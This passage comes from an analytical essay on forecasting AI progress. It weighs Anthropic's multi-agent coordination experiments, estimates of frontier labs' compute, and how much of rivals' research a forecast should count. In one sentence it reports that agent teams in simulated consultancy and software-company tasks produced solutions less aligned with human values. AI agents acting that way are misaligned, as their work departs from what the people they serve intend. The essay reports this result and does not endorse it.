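In another experiment, Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building an online fantasy game. Larger teams merged a smaller share of their proposed code changes into the shared program, and the share fell steeply for two older models. Eighty agents running Opus 4.6, one of the older models, proposed 980 changes but completed few of them. Teams running two newer models merged most of their changes, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Giving the agents fixed roles or appointing one of them chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

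The agents also repeated one another's choices. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate lines of work the same name. When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to make something impressive, more than half built one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to one another.

Work that divides easily went better. Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 software projects while sharing findings on a forum, and compared them with agents that each searched an assigned section of code alone. With the model Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws and the separate agents found 21, but the group generated about four times as much text and could search more of the code. Within the sections assigned to the separate agents, the two methods found a similar number of flaws for the same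 amount of generated text. The group also found 12 of the separate agents' 21 flaws, so the separate search added only nine to the group's 266. Anthropic still calls the methods largely complementary because only those 12 flaws were found by both.

Teams can also do better than individuals on work that is harder to divide. In other experiments, which simulated a consultancy and a software company, groups of agents produced solutions that were more useful than a single agent's but less aligned with human values.

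These results bear more on merging labs than on competition between them. The agents in the hidden-profile test were on the same side and free to talk, and most groups still failed to use what their members knew. A merged lab could fail in the same way, with one team knowing why a method doesn't work while another runs experiments to find out. The single agent with all the facts isn't a good model of a merged lab, because no researcher could keep track of everything several thousand colleagues have learned.

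The comparison with companies is loose in other ways. A lab can settle many disagreements by running an experiment, whereas Anthropic's groups could only talk and vote. Companies also have months to resolve them, and their researchers differ more than copies of one model do. The hidden-profile groups always had four members, so they can't show how performance changes with size, and none of the experiments measured λ. But the gap between Mythos 5 and the other models suggests that coordination could quickly become easier as AI agents take over more of the labs' research, which would soon make a λ based on human researchers out of date.

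## Which compute a forecast should count and how to discount it

A forecaster who has chosen a value for λ still has to decide how much compute to apply it to. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips. The five largest American labs together used around 6 million, and the world had about 16 million in operation. If λ is 0.5, a forecaster who counts all the world's chips instead of OpenAI's will predict progress three times as fast.

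### Four measures and their uses

| Measure | Recent size | What it helps to forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known training run | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP (Grok 4) | How good one model can be with given methods |
| One lab's research compute | About 0.9 million H100-equivalents (OpenAI, end of 2025) | How fast that lab improves |
| Frontier labs' total research compute | About 3 million, if all five labs divide their chips as OpenAI does | How fast methods improve across the field, after a discount |
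| All AI compute | About 16 million | How much AI the world can run, and how long the labs can keep growing |

The largest training run is the easiest of these measures to compare over long periods. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. But the size of the largest run has become a poor measure of how much research a lab does, as OpenAI's smaller run for GPT-5 showed.

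Labs now have far more chips than one training run needs. Running at a quarter of peak speed, as assumed earlier, half the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could have repeated Grok 4's training in under four weeks, or done a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about five days. *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) calculates that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could do 23 runs the size of GPT-4's each month, and projects that another Microsoft site will be able to do over 225 a month by the end of 2027.

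A lab's own research compute is a better basis for forecasting its progress than the total across frontier labs, but it omits what the lab learns from others. Forecasters who use the total include the other labs' compute, but they also assume that no experiment is duplicated and every result is shared.

Much of the world's AI compute has little to do with frontier research. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a few large technology companies own most AI compute. They rent chips to customers, supply their own labs, and run products such as systems that choose which posts and ads people see.

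The world total is still useful for estimating when the labs' growth will have to slow. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples. Their combined share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only about as fast as the world's chip supply.

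### How many chips each lab uses

In May 2026, Epoch AI published rough estimates for the end of 2025, followed by more detailed ones in September. All figures in this table are in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Lab | May estimate | September estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.4 together with Meta's lab | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1 or more | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
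| Meta's frontier lab | (included above) | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.6–0.7 | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |
| Total | about 5.75 | 6.13 | |

The 2.4 million comes from Epoch AI's guess that the Google and Meta labs together used roughly 15% of the 16 million operating worldwide. The first total uses 1 million for Anthropic and 0.65 million for xAI.

OpenAI's figure is among the more reliable ones because the company disclosed how much power its data centres use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts that power, 1.9 gigawatts, into a number of chips, using the mix of chips Nvidia was selling as OpenAI expanded. A second method, based on the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025, gave almost the same answer, 1.64 million.

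The estimate for Anthropic depends on a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's, although Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing that year. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for its chips. Outsiders don't know how Google and Meta each divide their chips between their frontier lab and their other businesses. The ranges are wide enough that Google DeepMind could easily have had more compute than OpenAI.

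The world total is uncertain too. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but new chips take time to install. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million were running, assuming a delay of one quarter. With a delay of two quarters, the total would be 12 million, and the five labs' share would rise from 38% to about half.

An H100-equivalent measures a chip's peak speed, so two labs with the same number of H100-equivalents can get different amounts of research done. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) counts one of Google's newest chips as 2.3 H100s because it can perform 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations a second. That comparison doesn't account for slow networks like the one that caused SpaceX trouble at Colossus 1. The estimates also cover only American labs, so a forecaster has to add Chinese labs separately.

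These stocks were badly out of date by December 2026. In the third quarter alone, Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equivalent to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is more than OpenAI's entire stock nine months earlier. Josh You finds that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. The ratios between the labs' stocks may stay accurate longer than the totals, but Anthropic has been gaining on OpenAI, and it now rents chips that xAI was using at the end of 2025. A forecaster who adds rented chips like these to one lab's stock must also subtract them from the other's.

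### Taking out the chips that serve users

Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute went to research in 2025. By that estimate, OpenAI had roughly 0.87 million H100-equivalents for research, excluding the chips that serve users. If the other four labs divided their compute the same way, they had a combined 2.19 million for research, which brings the total for all five to 3.06 million.

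About 60% of Anthropic's compute spending went to research in 2025, but the share was probably lower in the second quarter of 2026 because sales had grown so fast. Forlini reports that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute that quarter and had $11.6 billion in revenue. If 60% of the compute spending still went to research, serving customers would have cost only 19% of revenue, compared with 60% in 2025. At the 2025 rate, serving customers would have cost $7 billion, more than Anthropic's whole compute bill. These figures aren't enough to estimate how far the research share fell.

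Cloud companies also run the labs' models for their own customers. Microsoft's servers for OpenAI's models might increase OpenAI's total by as much as 25%, but Epoch AI leaves them out, partly because OpenAI may not be able to move them to research. Epoch AI includes the equivalent servers for Anthropic, about 10% of Anthropic's compute, because Anthropic pays for them. A forecaster interested in research should exclude both sets of servers.

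Research done by AI agents makes this separation harder. When an OpenAI researcher has an agent write code, the chips do the same kind of work as when they serve a customer, but for research. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. It also finds that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Chip counts will therefore increasingly understate how much research a lab's agents can do.

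### Two routes from compute to capability

Compute improves a lab's models through larger training runs and through better methods, but a rival's chips can help only with the methods.

If a lab's training compute grows fourfold in a year and methods become 3.5 times as efficient, its effective compute grows 14-fold. If only its rivals had bought new chips, the lab's effective compute would have grown at most 3.5-fold, and only if the rivals' results had reached the lab.

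Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turned this into a forecasting equation. They wanted to predict the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Whitfill and colleagues assumed that the time horizon depends on effective compute, and that the compute a lab uses for experiments determines how fast methods improve. Over the long run, their model gives

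growth in time horizon = γ × (growth in training compute + (λ ÷ β) × growth in experiment compute).

The growth rates here are logarithmic, so the rates for successive multiplications can be added. γ measures how much a larger training run helps when methods stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues estimated it at about 0.45 from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members differ in size but share methods. At that value, ten times the training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. λ and β are the exponents from the earlier growth equation.

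They also cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ ÷ β at OpenAI. If that is right, training runs and better methods contribute almost equally when all the inputs grow at the same rate. Whitfill and colleagues themselves estimated the 3.5-fold annual gain in methods used in the example, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 37.

### What the forecasting models count

In a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. Davidson counted the effective compute in the largest training run and guessed that the more capable AI would need 10,000 times as much as the less capable one. In the median simulation, the transition took three years.

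Davidson's model treats the economy as a whole and doesn't represent competing labs. In the model, AI automates more tasks whenever anyone completes a large enough training run. Epoch AI's GATE model works similarly, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Both models convert research effort into more efficient software and multiply the result by training compute. If research on methods forms a single pool, the lab doing the largest run automatically benefits from everyone's discoveries.

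The AI Futures Model follows a single "AGI project" with its own researchers and its own compute for experiments. In most of its simulations, the majority of progress towards AGI comes from software, so the source of the project's methods matters a lot. One input is the current pace of software progress, which already includes any help a real lab gets from its rivals. The difficulty is in predicting what happens after the project speeds up its own research.

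Suppose a lab automates its research and gets results 15 times as fast, but had been producing only 30% of the improvements it uses. If the other 70% keep arriving at the old pace, its methods improve

0.3 × 15 + 0.7 × 1 = 5.2 times as fast.

A defender of the single-project approach can reply that a leader far ahead of the field probably makes most of its own improvements. If rivals are close behind, they will probably automate their research at about the same time as the leader. Either case would bring the figure nearer to 15.

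Whitfill and colleagues also modeled a single lab, OpenAI. They reconstructed its research compute from 2018 to 2025, including experiments and final training runs but excluding compute used to serve users, and calculated the ratio between its growth and the growth in time horizon. They then applied that ratio to OpenAI's own projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In this model, agents reach a time horizon of one month in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend implies. Agents that succeed on month-long tasks 80% of the time arrive seven years later than under that trend.

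Their equation has no term for other labs. OpenAI was learning from rivals throughout those years, so the ratio attributes some of the rivals' contribution to OpenAI's compute. This doesn't distort the forecast as long as everyone's compute grows together. But if OpenAI's compute growth slowed and its rivals' didn't, the model would overestimate the delay, because useful methods would keep coming from other labs.

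The model also assumes that the supply of compute, not of researchers, limits how fast methods improve, so it rules out a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own improvement by doing the research. That assumption was easier to defend in 2025 than it is now, when agents do a growing share of the labs' research.

### Discounting rivals' research

A forecaster can include rivals without assuming that all their work is new and shared. A lab's useful research compute is

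own + s × (1 − d) × rivals',

where s is the share of rivals' findings that arrives in time to be useful, and d is the share of rivals' research that duplicates work already counted. That includes work that repeats another rival's experiments as well as the lab's own. (The example of merging three labs combined these two effects in a single share.)

With the May estimates, OpenAI has 1.7 million H100-equivalents and its rivals have 4.05 million. If s is 0.6 and d is 0.5, OpenAI's useful compute is

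1.7 + 0.6 × 0.5 × 4.05 ≈ 2.9 million.

That 2.9 million is about half the total of 5.75 million. At λ = 0.5, a forecaster who used the total would overstate the speed of progress by a factor of √(5.75 ÷ 2.9), or about 1.4. The September estimates are 3.06 million out of 6.13 million, which gives the same factor.

These numbers still include the chips that serve users, which must be subtracted for the formula to describe research. If every lab uses half its chips for research, OpenAI's useful research compute is 1.53 million out of 3.06 million, and the proportion stays the same. But if OpenAI uses 50% of its chips for research and its rivals use 70%, the total is 2.2 times OpenAI's useful research compute instead of 2 times.

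The values 0.6 and 0.5 are illustrative, since nobody has measured either one. An s of 0.6 could mean, for example, that findings take six months to reach other labs and stay useful for a year on average, with a constant chance of becoming obsolete each month. Under those assumptions, 61% of findings are still useful when they arrive. A delay of three months raises that to 78%, and one of nine months lowers it to 47%. If a fifth of findings never leave the lab, the six-month figure drops to 49%. Failed experiments also count as findings, and they hardly spread, so the true s could be lower than the speed of product releases suggests.

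The compute used for copying also lowers s. If reproducing a method takes a fifth of the compute used to discover it, as in the earlier example, only four-fifths of the discovery's value should count.

In the September estimates, which include the chips that serve users, OpenAI has 2.8 times as many chips as xAI. Under the formula, it has only about 1.3 times as much useful compute, because xAI can draw on more research from rivals. This may help explain why labs with very different budgets stay fairly close together. The comparison assumes that xAI learns of other labs' results as quickly as OpenAI does and has the staff and software to use them.

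A forecast should count rivals' compute only in the part that concerns methods. In Whitfill and colleagues' equation, useful research compute would therefore replace experiment compute, while the lab's own training compute would stay unchanged. If OpenAI's compute growth halved while its rivals' continued at the old rate, the original equation predicts that growth in time horizon would also halve. With s at 0.6 and d at 0.5, the adjusted equation predicts that growth in time horizon would initially fall by about 40%.

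### A constant discount doesn't change the trend

It is usually a mistake to slow down an existing projection to account for wasted compute. If half the industry's compute has been wasted all along, the progress of past years already reflects that waste.

Let k be the share of total research compute that is useful to the leading lab. The speed of progress is then proportional to

(k × total)<sup>λ</sup> = k<sup>λ</sup> × total<sup>λ</sup>.

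As long as k stays the same, k<sup>λ</sup> is a constant, and fitting the model to past data accounts for it. If total compute quadruples, useful compute quadruples too, whether k is 0.3 or 0.9. Whitfill and colleagues similarly note that their projections depend only on the slope of the compute path, not on its starting level.

The 1.4-fold overstatement affects only some forecasts that use industry totals. It arises when a forecaster measures how much progress a given amount of compute produces inside a single isolated lab, then plugs in the total compute of five labs. It can also arise when a forecaster compares scenarios in which the labs are organised differently.

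Changes in k do affect the trend. If f is the leader's share of the frontier labs' research compute, then

k = f + s × (1 − d) × (1 − f).

With OpenAI's share at 28%, k is about 0.5. The next table changes one thing at a time, starting from there.

| Change | Total research compute | Useful research compute | Speed at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More secrecy: s falls from 0.6 to 0.3 | Unchanged | −22% | −11% |
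| Entry: a sixth lab adds 0.5 million research chips | +16% | +10% | +5% |
| Concentration: the leader's share rises from 28% to 50% | Unchanged | +30% | +14% |

Anyone tracking only total compute would miss the effects of secrecy and concentration, and would expect an 8% gain from the new lab instead of 5%. The new lab would contribute even less if it outbid the leader for its chips. The table also leaves out the possibility that concentration reduces the variety of research or weakens rivalry.

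These changes are small compared with the growth in compute. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds that the world's total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If OpenAI went from learning nothing from its rivals to benefiting fully from everything they did, with no duplication, its useful research compute would rise 3.5-fold, or about one year's growth. A forecaster looking five years ahead should worry more about whether compute will keep growing than about the exact value of d.

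### Discounting the same waste twice

The opposite mistake is to underestimate progress by deducting for duplication that an industry-wide estimate of λ already includes.

Suppose an industry grows from one lab to five of equal size. Within a lab, λ is 0.7, and each lab gets 30% of the value of each rival's research. The research each lab can use rises from 1 to 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.2, so progress becomes 2.2<sup>0.7</sup> ≈ 1.74 times as fast. An economist who sees only that effort rose fivefold and speed rose 1.74-fold will calculate a λ of 0.34, because 5<sup>0.34</sup> ≈ 1.74.

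| Effort used | λ used | Predicted speed-up from one lab to five |
|---|---|---|
| Useful research, 2.2 | Within a lab, 0.7 | 1.74 (correct) |
| Total research, 5 | Whole industry, 0.34 | 1.74 (correct) |
| Useful research, 2.2 | Whole industry, 0.34 | 1.31 (too low) |
| Total research, 5 | Within a lab, 0.7 | 3.09 (too high) |

Both correct predictions account for duplication once. The low one deducts it twice, and the high one not at all.

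An industry-wide estimate of λ is reliable only if the industry keeps growing in the same way. If the five labs each quadruple in size and no others enter, redundancy stays constant and the within-lab value of 0.7 applies. Progress would then speed up by a factor of 4<sup>0.7</sup> ≈ 2.6, but with the industry value of 0.34, the predicted factor would be only 1.6. A λ estimated while many new companies were entering is therefore too low for a period in which existing ones expand.

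The estimate of 0.95 for λ ÷ β may also be biased because it uses only OpenAI's own inputs, while some of the improvement in OpenAI's methods must have come from research done elsewhere. The estimate is too high if outside research grew faster than OpenAI's, and too low if it grew more slowly.

### A procedure and a range of discounts

A forecaster can avoid these errors by working in this order:

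1. Decide what to forecast. For a single model, start with its training run. For a lab's progress, use its training compute and its useful research compute. Use all AI compute for questions about supply.
2. Count the chips each lab uses, whoever owns them. Remove those that serve users, and make sure that no rented chip appears under two labs.
3. To extend a past trend, apply no discount unless there is reason to expect a change in concentration, secrecy or the number of labs. If there is, adjust only for the change.
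4. To compare different arrangements, such as a merger or a new entrant, discount rivals' research and use a λ for a single lab, roughly 0.6 to 0.8. If the only λ available comes from industry totals, use it with the undiscounted total.
5. Repeat the calculation with several values of s and d.

The last table shows how much difference those values make. It uses the September estimates with OpenAI as the lab in question and assumes all five labs devote the same share of their chips to research.

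| Assumption | s | d | Discount on the total | Overstatement of speed, λ = 0.5 | Overstatement of speed, λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing arrives in time | 0 | any | 72% | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Slow spread, heavy overlap | 0.3 | 0.7 | 65% | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Slow spread, little overlap | 0.3 | 0.2 | 54% | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Fast spread, heavy overlap | 0.8 | 0.7 | 54% | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Middle values | 0.6 | 0.5 | 50% | 1.4 | 1.6 |
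| Fast spread, little overlap | 0.8 | 0.2 | 26% | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The top row is only a limiting case, since labs plainly do learn from one another. The other rows range from about 25% to 65%. Slow spread with little overlap and fast spread with heavy overlap give exactly the same discount, so a forecaster can get the pace of progress right without knowing which is true. But the difference matters when considering whether labs should share more. Raising s from 0.3 to 0.8 would increase OpenAI's useful research compute by 63% if d is 0.2, but by only 31% if d is 0.7.
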